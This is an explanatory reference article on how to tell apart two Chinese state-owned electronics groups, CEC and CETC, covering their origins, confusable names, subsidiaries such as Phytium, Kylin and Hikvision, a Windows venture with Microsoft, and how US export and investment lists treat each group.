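# China Electronics Corporation (CEC) and China Electronics Technology Group (CETC): how to tell them apart

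## Where the two groups came from and how their names differ

China Electronics Corporation (CEC) and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) are separate companies, both owned by China's central government. CEC dates from 1989 and is known for civilian computing, including Phytium processors and the Kylin operating system. CETC dates from 2002, grew out of military electronics laboratories, and controls the camera maker Hikvision.

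### One owner, two companies

CEC and CETC are both central state-owned groups, meaning that each has a parent company owned by the central government and many subsidiaries, some of them publicly traded. China has around a hundred such groups, in fields from oil to telephones. The hundred or so groups' combined assets passed 95 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, according to TMTPost's *China's Central SOEs See Assets Exceeding 95 Trillion Yuan* (2026).

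The government holds its shares through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), founded in 2003. SASAC approves a group's annual accounts, its distribution of profits and any merger or change of capital, while the group's own board decides on business plans and investments. SASAC also gives the groups general direction. *Central SOEs urged to push upgrading* (Zhong, 2025) reports that in December 2025 SASAC's chairman told the heads of the groups which industries the government wanted to develop in the coming year, including quantum technology and 6G.

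The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) often come up in connection with CEC and CETC, but neither owns either group. MIIT makes policy for the electronics and telecommunications industries, regardless of who owns the firms. SASTIND, which answers to MIIT, oversees the defence industry and licenses companies to develop and make weapons. CETC has the more obvious link to SASTIND, but CEC also has a department for military work, and one of its deputy general managers in 2018 was a former SASTIND official. A link to SASTIND therefore doesn't reliably show which group a company belongs to.

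Shareholdings do not distinguish the two groups either. In mid-2024, SASAC held 90 percent of CETC and the national social security fund held 10 percent, according to the notes to CETC's accounts (中国电子科技集团, *财务报表附注*, 2024). The government decided on the same split for CEC in December 2018, according to a credit rating report (中诚信证评, *中国电子信息产业集团有限公司公开发行2019年可交换公司债券（第一期）信用评级报告*, 2019).

CEC and CETC are still separate companies. Each has its own board, accounts and debts, and Chinese competition law treats companies under SASAC as separate businesses. In 2023, for example, CETC was taking over about 67 percent of Hualu, an electronics and media group, from SASAC free of charge. The deal still went through merger review, which would have been unnecessary if a common owner were enough to make CETC and Hualu a single business. The public notice of the deal, 北京市市场监管局's *经营者集中简易案件公示表*, lists the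 installation of "smart city" systems as a market in which the two overlapped.

CETC also absorbed an entire central group in June 2021, when Potevio, a telecommunications firm with some military business, became its subsidiary, as Grevatt reported in *China's CETC absorbs defence IT rival*. No comparable merger has joined CEC and CETC.

### Two departures from one ministry

Both groups go back to the Ministry of Electronics Industry, which was responsible for China's electronics and computer sector and also ran research for the armed forces. The ministry had a restless history. It merged with the machinery ministry in 1988, came back under its old name in 1993, and gave way in 1998 to a Ministry of Information Industry, the predecessor of MIIT. (The last change is in FAS's *Ministry of Electronics Industry [MEI]* (2000), part of a guide to China's weapons industry by the Federation of American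 Scientists, a Washington research group.)

CEC was the first of the two groups to leave the ministry. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the company in January 1989, and its official founding date is 26 May of that year. An official profile, Belt and Road Portal's *China Electronics Corporation* (2016), traces it to the former electronics ministry and a "government restructuring". No ministry had that name in 1989, so CEC came out of the electronics side of the joint ministry. In 1991 the government merged it into another corporation, 中国电子工业总公司, roughly "China National Electronics Industry Corporation", and in 1993 the State Council approved its return to operation. Two years later the ministry authorised CEC to manage the state's assets in all the enterprises under the ministry, according to the rating agency 中诚信证评. These enterprises were companies and factories, and the agency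 does not mention research institutes.

The institutes stayed with the ministry until 2002. CETC says in its accounts that it was built from some of the electronics research institutes that the Ministry of Information Industry ran directly, and from the enterprises those institutes had set up. Sources give two founding dates because CETC was legally registered on 25 February 2002 and officially founded on 1 March. The new group had 46 institutes, 26 companies and 53,000 staff, according to China Education and Research Network's *China Reshapes Research Institutes on Electronics* (2002). The minister, Wu Jichuan, called it revolutionary to turn institutes into a business group, and CETC's first general manager, Lu Xinkui, knew of no other case. Some experts hoped the change would push closed institutes into the market.

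The laboratories were older than their new parent company. According to Luce's *A Model Company* (2012), many date from the late 1950s and 1960s, and they supplied the electronics for China's first nuclear bomb, guided missile and satellite. Luce also found that most continued their existing research after 2002, more or less autonomously. This is one reason people still refer to an institute by its number without naming the parent company.

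The two groups' stated purposes reflect their different origins. CEC wants to be a "national team" (a state-backed champion) in network security and the information industry, according to its entry in a directory of central groups, China Daily's *China Electronics Corporation (CEC)* (2019). For CETC, an official profile, Belt and Road Portal's *China Electronics Technology Group Corporation* (2016), names both national defence and the economy, and lists the group among the ten big military industry groups. CETC used to be blunter. Luce quotes its "sacred mission" of "rich country, strong army", and adds that the group had toned down the most jingoistic language on its website since about 2006. These are self-descriptions, and CEC's omits its military work, but they fit the history as statements of which business comes first in each group.

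### The institutes on an American page of 1998

FAS's *China Electronics Corporation [CEC]* (1998), a much older source, seems to contradict this account. It lists six missile and space establishments under a "China Electronics Corporation", which it places under the electronics ministry. They include Institute 10 in Chengdu, Institute 14 in Nanjing with 5,500 employees, Institute 18 in Tianjin, which made solar panel batteries, and Institute 54 in Shijiazhuang with 4,000 employees. The corporation's products were radars, tracking stations and electronics for spacecraft. This is close to a description of CETC, which was founded four years later.

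At least two of the institutes now certainly belong to CETC. Luce discusses the 54th as a CETC institute, and a stock exchange filing by a CETC subsidiary, 电科蓝天's *关于董事会换届选举的公告* (2026), lists the 18th as CETC's as of July 2026. Institutes 10 and 14 also go by CETC's name. Institute 504, also on the list, makes satellite payloads and belongs to the space industry, outside both groups. The attributions for these last three rest on common usage, not on a filing like the one for the 18th.

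Whether today's CEC once owned CETC's laboratories depends first on whether the corporation of 1998 is the same legal body as the present one. It could instead be the similarly named corporation that absorbed CEC in 1991, but that one seems to have been short-lived. China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials, lists posts at the "China National Electronics Industrial Corporation" only from 1991 to 1993. The federation's source was a French aerospace magazine of October 1996, and by then CEC was operating under its own name again.

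The street address in the contact details, 27 Wanshou Road in Beijing, was the ministry's, and the telex code contained the ministry's initials. CETC now has its head office at that address, while CEC has moved its own to Shenzhen, according to the notes to CEC's accounts, 中国电子's *财务报表附注* (2025). The address alone would therefore suggest CETC, but the fax number points to CEC. It was 821-3745, and in 2018 CEC was still using 6821-3745; Beijing added the 6 to its older numbers when they went from seven digits to eight. Together with the dates, this makes it very likely that the federation meant today's CEC.

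This does not mean that CEC owned the institutes. CEC's 1995 authority covered the ministry's enterprises, and CETC received its institutes from the ministry in 2002. The official biography of one engineer, Zhang Dongchen, is consistent with this. He worked at the 54th institute under the electronics ministry and then the information ministry, and finally ran it under CETC. The biography never places the institute under CEC. Biographies are weak evidence of ownership, since they often give the name of a parent from the wrong period. China Vitae lists one engineer at the electronics ministry's 13th institute until 2003, five years after that ministry closed, and the 2026 filing lists another at CETC's 13th institute from 1990, twelve years before CETC opened. Still, none of these biographies names CEC.

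The most likely explanation is that the ministry was confused with a corporation that shared its building and telex line, though a document on the institutes' legal status between 1993 and 1998 could still disprove this. For now, the 1998 list is good evidence that the two groups share a predecessor, but it does little to show that CETC split off from CEC.

### The names, character by character

In Chinese the full names overlap at both ends and differ in the middle.

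| | CEC | CETC |
|---|---|---|
| Full Chinese name | 中国电子信息产业集团有限公司 | 中国电子科技集团有限公司 |
| Word by word | China – electronics – information – industry – group – limited company | China – electronics – science and technology – group – limited company |
| Short form | 中国电子 (Zhongguo Dianzi) | 中国电科 (Zhongguo Dianke) |
| Usual English name | China Electronics Corporation | China Electronics Technology Group Corporation |
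| Company registration code | 91110000100010249W | 91110000710929498G |

In their Chinese names, CEC is an "information industry" group and CETC is a "science and technology" group. This matches their origins, since CEC received factories and CETC received laboratories. CEC's English name, "China Electronics Corporation", omits both "information industry" and "group", so it looks like a shortened form of CETC's name or the name of CETC's parent.

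The short forms are also easy to confuse. CEC calls itself 中国电子 ("China Electronics"), which is also the first four characters of CETC's full name. A search for CEC's short form will therefore bring up CETC as well, and a writer who shortens CETC's name to its first four characters ends up with CEC's. CETC's short form, 中国电科, takes one character from "electronics" (电子) and one from "science and technology" (科技), so the two short forms differ only in their last character. Anyone working from the history may also be confused because CEC's name includes "information industry", the name of the ministry that CETC came out of.

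CETC's English name varies slightly between sources. It is "Electronics Technology" in the Belt and Road Portal's profile and "Electronic Technology" in the directory entry, China Daily's *China Electronic Technology Group Corporation (CETC)* (2019). Both names refer to the same group. Where a document gives the registration code, that code identifies one legal entity, however the name is translated.

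Subsidiaries are harder to tell apart because both groups use the prefix 中电 (Zhongdian), formed from the first characters of the Chinese words for "China" and "electronics". 中电熊猫, the display maker CEC Panda, belongs to CEC, while 中电国基北方, which shares its party secretary with the 13th institute, belongs to CETC. Power companies use the prefix too, because 电 by itself means electricity. Hong Kong's electricity utility CLP Holdings, for example, is 中电控股. The longer prefix 中电科 is a much better sign of CETC, as in 中电科数字, a publicly traded technology company whose short name on the exchange is 电科数字. It is not conclusive, though, since 科 may just be the first half of 科技, a word many Chinese technology companies have in their names. When a name has only 中电, the only safe way to identify the group is to look up the controlling shareholder.

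Most numbered institutes in military electronics belong to CETC, but CEC also has one, the Sixth Research Institute in Beijing, so a number alone does not reliably identify the group.

### Separate managements in 2026

The groups were still separate in the summer of 2026, when CEC got a new general manager. On 24 July an official of the Communist Party's Central Organisation Department, which handles senior appointments, told CEC's leaders that Li Jun would take the post, according to 第一财经's *李峻任中国电子信息产业集团有限公司董事、总经理、党组副书记* (2026). Li also became a director and deputy party secretary of CEC, and was removed as deputy general manager of China Aerospace Science and Technology, a rocket and satellite group. The general manager's post had been empty for about a year, since Li Ligong left it to become chairman, the trade journalist 康 (2026) reported in *著名央企中国电子集团新来了总经理 一宣布令业界恍然大悟！*. Within a week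 CEC had another new deputy party secretary, He Xiaobai, from the power company China Southern Power Grid. He Xiaobai's predecessor had left in June to run China Mobile, according to 吴 (2026) in *中国电子集团空缺的三把手到任 由南方电网原三把手贺晓柏接任*.

Such moves are routine, and they do not tie the groups together. 吴 (2026) noted in *独家：中国电信集团原副总经理李峻升职 调回中国电子集团任总经理* that Li had previously worked at both CEC and China Telecom. Managers have also moved between CEC and CETC. Zhang Dongchen, the engineer from the 54th institute, became a deputy general manager of CETC and later left to join CEC, where he became general manager.

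CETC's companies, meanwhile, continued to operate under their own parent. 电科蓝天, the company behind the July filing, gave its parent's name as 中国电子科技集团有限公司, CETC's full name, when it nominated candidates for a new board. The shareholders of 中电科数字 elected a new board on 31 July, a week after Li's appointment at CEC, according to 电科数字's *关于董事会完成换届及聘任高级管理人员、证券事务代表的公告* (2026).

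## What each group owns and does

CEC consists mainly of manufacturing and software companies. CETC is still centred on its laboratories, and its companies grew out of them. CETC now has clearly higher revenue than CEC, though the two had similar revenue in the mid-2010s.

### How big each group is

| | CEC | CETC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 130,000 (2019) | about 150,000 (late 2010s) |
| Research institutes | one numbered institute | 47 (2021) |
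| Publicly traded companies | 14 (2019) | 8 (2019) |
| Latest revenue | at least $33.2 billion (2025) | about $56 billion (2023) |

CEC had revenue of 196.58 billion yuan in 2015, according to the World Economic Forum's *China Electronics Corporation*, and CETC had 204.18 billion yuan in 2017, according to its China Daily directory entry. CETC pulled ahead in 2021, when it absorbed Potevio. Grevatt put CETC's revenue at about $35 billion in 2019 and the merged group's at more than $50 billion.

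The 2023 figure for CETC, 395.8 billion yuan, comes from a company database, Craft's *China Electronics Technology Group*. Craft wrongly labels CETC a private company, so it shouldn't be relied on alone, but its revenue figure is consistent with Grevatt's. The figure for CEC is a minimum, based on the cut-off for the 2026 Fortune Global 500, which ranks the world's largest companies by revenue. The cut-off was $33.2 billion, according to EnergyTrend's *Huawei, BYD, CATL, and Tongwei Listed on the 2026 Fortune Global 500* (2026). CEC ranked 451st (Shenzhen government, 2026), with only 49 companies below it, so its revenue was probably not far above the cut-off.

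CETC has grown a great deal without collecting many more laboratories. By 2021 it had 47 institutes, only one more than at its founding, according to a broker's report, 东方证券's *中国电科：科技国家队，军工主战场* (2021), but its staff had nearly tripled. The growth must have come from larger institutes and from companies, including Hikvision. (Older profiles of CETC also count 58 or 48 "member units", which are not the same thing as institutes.)

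### CEC's processor, operating system and computer

CEC is known for domestic computing, but its 2022 accounts also list property development, water treatment projects, car parts and clothing sales among its lines of business. Great Wall, its computer maker, had revenue of 15.8 billion yuan in 2025, less than 7 percent of the group's total.

Phytium, Kylin and Great Wall supply different parts of the same computer. Phytium designs the processor, Kylin is the operating system, and Great Wall builds the machine. The parts have to match because a program compiled for one instruction set, the basic commands a processor can carry out, will not run directly on another. Most Windows computers use the x86 instruction set of Intel and AMD. Phytium uses the one from Arm, a British company whose designs are also in most mobile phones. Kylin has versions for both.

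CEC founded Phytium in 2014 with the government of Tianjin's Binhai New Area and the Tianjin Advanced Technology Research Institute, according to Phytium's company profile. It began as a joint company, although Caixin's *U.S. Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Trade Blacklist* (2021) describes it simply as CEC's chipmaking unit. Phytium has separate processor series for servers, desktop computers and embedded devices (machines with a computer built in).

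Phytium's business grew mainly through government demand. It delivered 200,000 processors in 2019 and 1.5 million in 2020, and about 80 percent went to government clients, Caixin reported. Software is the harder part of replacing Intel. By June 2025, Phytium and its partners had "adapted or were adapting" more than 72,000 types of software, by the company's own count. That total includes unfinished work, and an office may still be unable to switch if one essential program is missing.

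"Domestic" also needs qualification. Phytium designs its chips in China, but they use Arm's instruction set, and in April 2021 the company was still buying chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. An office that replaces its Intel computers with Phytium ones therefore still depends on some foreign technology.

CEC formed Kylin Software in 2020 by combining two companies, China Standard Software and Tianjin Kylin. Kylin released version 11 of its operating system in August 2025. According to Wu (2025), this was the first commercial operating system in China built on version 6.6 of the Linux kernel, the core of a free system maintained by programmers around the world. Version 11 has a built-in AI assistant, and its security tools include encrypted file transfer and a function that blocks screenshots. It works with the main Chinese processors, not only Phytium's. Wu reports more than 16 million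 Kylin installations, in fields such as government, finance and energy.

Kylin, CEC's best-known civilian software, is partly a product of military research. The National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces, began developing it in 2001 under a state programme to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and intended it for the military and other government bodies. Early versions borrowed heavily from FreeBSD, a free American system, as one of the developers confirmed in 2006. Kylin moved to Linux with version 3.0. In 2010 the university and China Standard Software agreed to produce a joint version, NeoKylin, for government offices, defence and industry. By 2015, 42 percent of the personal computers that Dell sold in China ran NeoKylin.

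The evidence of a military origin is weaker for Phytium. Its profile lists no military university among the founders. In 2021 the US Commerce Department included Phytium among seven organisations that it linked to supercomputers for China's military. That allegation concerns the processors' purpose and does not establish where their design came from.

CEC can control Great Wall with about 40 percent of its shares because no other shareholder has as much as 2 percent. The summary of Great Wall's 2025 annual report (中国长城, 2026) lists 中国电子有限公司 as the largest shareholder, with 39.35 percent. This is a holding company under CEC, and its name is CEC's Chinese short form with "limited company" added. Another CEC subsidiary, 中电金投, holds 0.78 percent.

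Great Wall sells desktops, laptops and servers to party and government offices, and also makes bank terminals and power supplies. Its sales grew by 11 percent in 2025, but despite its protected government market it lost 56 million yuan, after a loss of almost 1.5 billion the year before. Without one-off items, the 2025 loss would have been 650 million yuan.

Great Wall also has a division for military and other specialised equipment. It makes radio and satellite navigation equipment, specialised computers, displays for spacecraft, and instruments for detecting and observing things at sea. The company describes the division as a core supplier of specialised communications for defence. So the company that makes CEC's office computers also does some of the work people usually associate with CETC.

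### CETC's institutes

CETC's institutes develop, and in many cases also manufacture, the electronics inside larger military systems. The 14th institute specialises in radar, and the 18th makes power sources, such as solar cells and batteries for satellites. FAS gives the 10th institute's older English name as the Southwest Institute of Electronics Technology, and such names can also make one laboratory look like two. According to 东方证券, CETC's research, production and support system covers electronic equipment for every branch of the armed forces.

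CETC also has an academy in Beijing that works on combining parts into complete systems. An early-warning aircraft, for example, needs a large radar, communications, displays and computers that combine the sensor data. In a recruitment notice, 中国电子科技集团公司电子科学研究院 (2016) described itself as the group's overall systems institute, with more than a thousand staff. Its work included large military information systems and aircraft electronics. One of its researchers was Wang Xiaomo, whom the notice calls the father of China's early-warning aircraft. The academy has no number in its name, so a search for numbered institutes would miss one of CETC's most important laboratories.

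CETC also installs equipment, and between 2016 and 2019 it built fixed and floating sensor platforms in the northern South China Sea, between Hainan and the Paracel Islands. Defence is CETC's core purpose, whereas CEC's defence business, if Great Wall is representative, is a division within a computer company.

### From the 52nd institute to Hikvision

CETC's best-known company, Hikvision, makes surveillance cameras and recorders and sells mostly to civilian customers. Engineers from the 52nd institute in Hangzhou founded it in 2001, shortly before CETC was created, when the institute still belonged to the information ministry.

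CETC owns all of CETHIK, a holding company in Hangzhou. CETHIK and the 52nd institute hold shares in Hikvision, and through them CETC controlled 41.88 percent of the company around 2020, according to *Hikvision, Corporate Governance, and the Risks of Chinese Technology*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The percentage shifts a little when Hikvision issues or buys back shares, so an exact current figure should come from its latest annual report.

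CETHIK's Chinese name, 中电海康, begins with the ambiguous prefix 中电, as does that of 中电金投, the CEC subsidiary that owns shares in Great Wall.

CSIS disputes Hikvision's description of itself as independent, citing evidence beyond the shareholding. CETHIK included Hikvision's revenue and employees in its own figures. Chen Zongnian was chairman of Hikvision, head of the 52nd institute and Communist Party secretary of CETHIK at the same time. Hikvision's 2015 annual report also described its controlling shareholder as owned by the central state. This is strong evidence that CETC controls the company, but weaker evidence about day-to-day decisions, since the same people could run the camera business much as any other managers would.

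CETC supplies weapons, but cameras are also a large part of what it sells. Hikvision's revenue in 2018 was more than $7 billion, about a fifth of CETC's that year.

Some of CETC's civilian work is for the police. In 2016 and 2017 Hikvision signed contracts worth $272 million with the police in Xinjiang, the region in western China where the authorities subject Uighur Muslims to intrusive surveillance. Reporters in 2017 counted 27 bids by CETC itself for government contracts in the region, including one for facial recognition in Hotan Prefecture. In 2016 the government asked CETC to develop software to identify potential terrorists from data on people's jobs, hobbies and spending. A simple division into "civilian CEC" and "military CETC" omits this police technology, which is distinct from both the institutes' military electronics and ordinary consumer business.

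### What Potevio added

CETC became larger and more civilian when it merged with Potevio in June 2021. Potevio worked on wireless communication, semiconductors and 5G networks. Grevatt reported that Potevio supplied the armed forces but that its main business was civilian, and that the merger was meant to make CETC more resilient to US sanctions.

Jiesai, a publicly traded CETC company in Guangzhou, now trades as 普天科技, using Potevio's Chinese name. A half-year report from 普天科技 (2024) lists the old name and gives contact addresses at "cetcpotevio.com". CETC already had this company before it gained Potevio in 2021, but someone tracing that year's gains could easily count it by mistake.

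### The Windows venture with Microsoft

While CEC was building an alternative to Windows, CETC became Microsoft's partner in selling Windows to the Chinese government. Microsoft and CETC reached a first agreement in September 2015. On 16 December, Microsoft announced in *Bringing Windows 10 to Public Sector Customers in China* (2015) a joint venture in Beijing, provisionally called C&M Information Technologies. It was to serve government agencies and state-owned companies in fields such as energy, telecommunications and transport. The venture still needed approval from Chinese regulators, and the government had yet to approve the software.

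C&M was to be the only company selling these customers a special Windows 10 image, a ready-made copy of the system, with its settings and extra programs, that technicians can install on many computers. The image would include antivirus software chosen by the government. C&M would also activate the copies, distribute security updates, provide support and pass on customers' requirements for later versions. Microsoft kept ownership of the core Windows technology, while CETC gained a part in adapting and distributing Windows.

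Windows 10 China Government Edition appeared in May 2017, after two years of work with the government on a security review, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 10 China Government Edition and the new Surface Pro* (2017). C&M started from Windows 10 Enterprise, the ordinary edition for large organisations, and used that edition's management tools to remove features that officials did not need, such as the online storage service OneDrive. The government could control updates and telemetry, the technical data that Windows sends to Microsoft, and could use its own encryption methods. Lenovo was to be one of the first manufacturers to sell computers with the edition preinstalled.

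The first three customers to try it were China's customs service, the city of Shanghai and Westone Information Technology. Westone is an information security company controlled by CETC, and its shares now trade as 电科网安, which contains part of CETC's short name. Because CETC is also one of the venture's owners, Westone's trial is little evidence of outside demand. The customs and Shanghai trials are better evidence that government bodies were interested, but they were only pilots and don't show that the product came into general use.

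The edition is based on Windows 10 Enterprise, and Microsoft ended routine support for the standard version of that system in October 2025. An office that still uses the 2017 release needs special support or a newer system, so it again faces the choice between Windows and a domestic replacement.

### An office replaces its computers

Suppose a city office has 200 ageing Windows computers with Intel processors, a payroll program written for Windows, and a few dozen printers.

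The office could switch to CEC's products by buying Great Wall desktops that have Phytium processors and run Kylin. Its payroll program would not run on them as it is, because the developers compiled it for a different operating system and instruction set. The office would have to obtain a Kylin version for Arm processors, switch to another program, or use one that runs in a web browser. The technicians would also have to find printer drivers (the small programs that let a computer control a printer), and the staff would have to learn a new system. The office would no longer need Microsoft's permission or Intel's chips.

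Based on Microsoft's 2017 description of the product from CETC's venture, the office could have bought Lenovo computers with the government edition installed. The payroll program and most of the printers would probably have worked as before. C&M would have handled activation and updates, and the government would have decided what data left the machines. But the underlying code would still have been Microsoft's, and new versions would have depended on whether the company was willing and legally free to supply them.

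The government edition addresses the fear that a foreign system might leak data or accept unwanted changes. Kylin on a Phytium computer also addresses the fear that a foreign supplier might be cut off, but switching to it is much harder. Because Kylin has an x86 version, the office could install it on its Intel machines first and replace the hardware later. This would spread the cost, though the office would still have to deal with the payroll program.

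Orient Securities (东方证券) lists domestically controlled hardware and software among CETC's competitive businesses, so CETC was selling replacements for foreign technology as well as a government version of Windows. The choice of Windows or Kylin therefore doesn't fully match the two groups' policies.

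## Which US lists name which group

Both parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and on a Treasury list of companies whose securities Americans are banned from trading. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports, instead covers individual units, including Phytium from CEC, and Hikvision and at least ten numbered institutes from CETC. Neither parent appears to be on it.

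### What each list does

The Entity List restricts sales to the companies on it. An exporter needs a Commerce Department licence to send a listed company American goods or technology, or certain foreign products that depend on either. The department presumes it will refuse licences for Phytium and the institutes added in 2018. The list does not stop Americans from buying a listed company's products or shares.

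The Pentagon's Section 1260H list had little direct effect at first. *DOD's Expanding List of Chinese Military Companies* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advised that American businesses could still deal with a listed company, though a listing might signal further measures. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign contracts directly with listed companies, as Tech Times reported in *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). The US defence act for 2024 created this ban, which also covers companies that a listed company controls.

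The Treasury's investment list (formally the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List) bars Americans from buying or selling publicly traded securities of the companies it names, but it doesn't restrict ordinary trade with them.

| List | What it restricts | CEC | CETC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce) | Exports to the company | Phytium | Numbered institutes; Hikvision |
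| Section 1237 list (Pentagon, 2020–21) | Investment, from November 2020 | Parent; Panda Electronics | Parent; Hikvision |
| Section 1260H list (Pentagon, June 2026) | Pentagon contracts | Parent; four subsidiaries | Parent; three institutes; Hikvision and four other companies in separate entries |
| Investment list (Treasury, 2021) | Trading in securities | Parent; two Panda companies | Parent; Hikvision |

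A company that is not on the Entity List may still face some export restrictions. The Commerce Department restricts certain sales to any Chinese military end user and keeps a separate list of such users. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks arms-related trade, notes in *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment* that this list is not exhaustive.

### The Pentagon's first list

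CETC and Hikvision were among the first 20 companies that the Pentagon named under Section 1237. The names became public on 24 June 2020 in a letter to Senator Tom Cotton, according to the law firm Steptoe's *US Department of Defense Publishes Update to List*. The Pentagon added CEC at the end of August, in a second group of 11 companies. Panda Electronics, a CEC subsidiary, was already in the first group.

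The Pentagon listed CEC two months after CETC, but that doesn't show it considered CEC less military. The August group in the Department of Defense's *Qualifying Entities Prepared in Response to Section 1237* included the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which develops ballistic missiles, along with two chemical companies and the operator of the Three Gorges Dam.

Under the broad legal test, a company qualified if it did business in the United States and was owned or controlled by, or affiliated with, the Chinese armed forces or any Chinese government ministry. The law firm Wiley quotes the definition in *Department of Defense Releases List of Companies Tied to Chinese Military*. Both groups easily qualified because they came out of a ministry and still belonged to the state.

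The list gained legal force on 12 November 2020, when President Trump banned Americans from trading securities of the companies on it. In June 2021 the Pentagon withdrew it and published the first Section 1260H list, which also included CEC, CETC and Hikvision.

### Subsidiaries added and removed

The Section 1260H list of January 2025, published in the Federal Register (2025), named companies without giving reasons. It placed one subsidiary, China International Information Services, under CEC and eight companies under CETC: Hikvision, Westone, Anhui Sun Create, Glarun, Guangzhou GCI, Phoenix Optics, Shanghai East China Computer and Taiji.

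The Pentagon's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*, published in the Federal Register in June 2026, reorganised the CEC and CETC entries. It removed the one CEC subsidiary listed and added four others: the China Information Security Research Institute, IRICO Group, Shenzhen CEC Blue Ocean Holdings and CEC's Sixth Research Institute. The notice does not list Phytium, Kylin Software or Great Wall, the companies behind CEC's domestic computer, but the contracting ban could still apply to them if CEC controls them.

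CETC's entry now contains three laboratories, the 14th, 15th and 32nd institutes, and none of the eight companies. Five of the companies have entries of their own, some under new names:

- Hikvision
- CETC Cyberspace Security Technology, formerly Westone
- CETC Digital Technology, formerly Shanghai East China Computer
- CETC Potevio Science & Technology, formerly Guangzhou GCI
- Phenix Optical, formerly Phoenix Optics

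The Pentagon removed the other three, Anhui Sun Create, Glarun and Taiji, without giving a reason. Glarun and Taiji are usually associated with the 14th and 15th institutes, so the Pentagon may have been replacing the companies with the laboratories behind them. That doesn't explain the removal of Anhui Sun Create, which belongs to the 38th institute. The company also stayed on a separate list, the Entity List, where Commerce had put it and that institute in 2018.

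Although Hikvision has moved to its own entry, the Pentagon still describes it as "indirectly owned" by SASAC, which holds that stake through CETC. An earlier measure, the defence act for 2019, separately stopped federal agencies from buying Hikvision's video surveillance equipment.

### The reasons the Pentagon gave in 2026

In its June 2026 notice, the Pentagon's only stated reason for listing CEC is that SASAC directly owns and controls it. The Pentagon gives the same reason for CETC, but adds that CETC is directly affiliated with the industry ministry (MIIT) and the defence industry regulator (SASTIND), and indirectly affiliated with the armed forces. Because of these three affiliations, it also calls CETC a military-civil fusion contributor, meaning a company that helps China's defence industry by sharing civilian technology or resources.

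The Pentagon evidently does not record every military tie it could use to list a company. Its only reason for listing CEC is direct ownership and control by SASAC, but this does not mean it regards CEC as a state-owned civilian company. China South Industries makes munitions, assault vehicles and light weapons, and the Pentagon gives the same single reason for listing it. China State Shipbuilding, which builds submarines and aircraft carriers, also has only a short entry about SASAC ownership.

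The military-civil fusion label is no better a measure of military work. The Pentagon applies it to the online retailer Alibaba and the electric car maker NIO, but not to the arms maker China South Industries. The Pentagon says it applies the label to Norinco, another arms maker, because Norinco is affiliated with SASAC. CEC is also affiliated with SASAC but does not have the label.

Oddly, the Pentagon describes Hikvision, a camera maker, as directly affiliated with China's armed forces, but CETC, which has radar laboratories, as only indirectly affiliated. It calls both companies military-civil fusion contributors, but for different reasons. For Hikvision, it cites state funding connected with the company's designation as a "Single Champion", a title that China gives to leading manufacturers of particular products.

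Changes to the law help explain why the Pentagon's reasons are so short. According to the Wisconsin Project, to be listed in 2021 a company had to belong to the armed forces, act for them or be a military-civil fusion contributor. Congress has since amended the definition, and the Pentagon now treats SASAC ownership as enough. It therefore did not need to describe CEC's military work once it had established that CEC belonged to SASAC and did business in the United States.

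The notice is therefore useful evidence about CETC, because in it the Pentagon asserts that CETC has specific ties to the defence regulator and the armed forces. It contains very little evidence about CEC either way.

The courts may limit which ties justify a listing. The memory chip maker CXMT sued the Pentagon in August 2026. Its case will test whether broad links to MIIT or SASAC are enough, the lawyer Mark Shi said in ChinaTechNews's *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026). A win for CXMT may not help CEC, because the Pentagon alleges direct ownership in CEC's case and only affiliations in CXMT's. In November the Pentagon removed the drug services company WuXi AppTec from its list after a judge issued a preliminary injunction, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026). The judge allowed the Pentagon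 to list WuXi again if it explained its evidence accurately.

### The Treasury's lists

President Biden replaced Trump's investment ban in June 2021 with *Executive Order 14032* (Federal Register, 2021). It covers 59 companies, including CEC, CETC, Hikvision and two Panda companies. The new ban took effect on 2 August 2021, and investors had until 3 June 2022 to sell what they already held.

Neither parent company's shares trade on an exchange, but the order's ban on securities also covers bonds, which CEC has issued. The order applies only to companies in its annex and any the Treasury adds later. Great Wall was not in the annex, so the ban on CEC's securities did not automatically extend to Great Wall's shares.

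The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2021) lists the two groups in different categories. It lists CETC among companies that operate, or have operated, in China's defence sector. It lists CEC only among companies that own, or belong to, a company that is in the defence or surveillance sector or on the list. CEC was probably included because of Panda, since both Panda companies are in the defence category. Hikvision is in both the defence and surveillance categories.

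These categories are better evidence of a difference between the groups than the Pentagon's later reasons, because they correctly place the arms maker China South Industries under defence. But the defence category also included China Mobile and the oil company CNOOC, so the White House was not using a strict definition of defence work. It may not have needed CEC's military business to justify including the group.

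The Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals list is a much harsher measure, which freezes a company's American assets and bars Americans from almost all dealings with it. The Treasury added CEIEC, an electronics trading company, to this list on 30 November 2020. It accused CEIEC of helping Venezuela's Maduro government restrict internet access and spy on political opponents, according to Thompson Hine's *OFAC Sanctions China National Electronics Import and Export Corporation (CEIEC)* (2020).

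CEIEC is usually described as a CEC company. In 2021 the Wisconsin Project noted that CEC had subsidiaries or affiliates on this list, without naming them, but did not say the same of CETC. The harshest of these sanctions therefore seems to apply to a CEC company, and for political surveillance rather than weapons. Sanctions on a subsidiary do not apply to its parent.

### The Entity List

Commerce has listed units of the two groups at different times and for quite different reasons.

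| Unit | Group | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th, 20th and 54th institutes | CETC | 14 May 2001 | Risk of use in missiles |
| 13th and 55th institutes | CETC | 1 August 2018 | Illicit purchases for military use |
| 14th and 38th institutes | CETC | 1 August 2018 | Unacceptable risk of military use |
| Hikvision | CETC | October 2019 | Repression in Xinjiang |
| 7th institute | CETC | August 2020 | Military outposts in the South China Sea |
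| Phytium | CEC | 8 April 2021 | Acquiring American goods to support military programmes |

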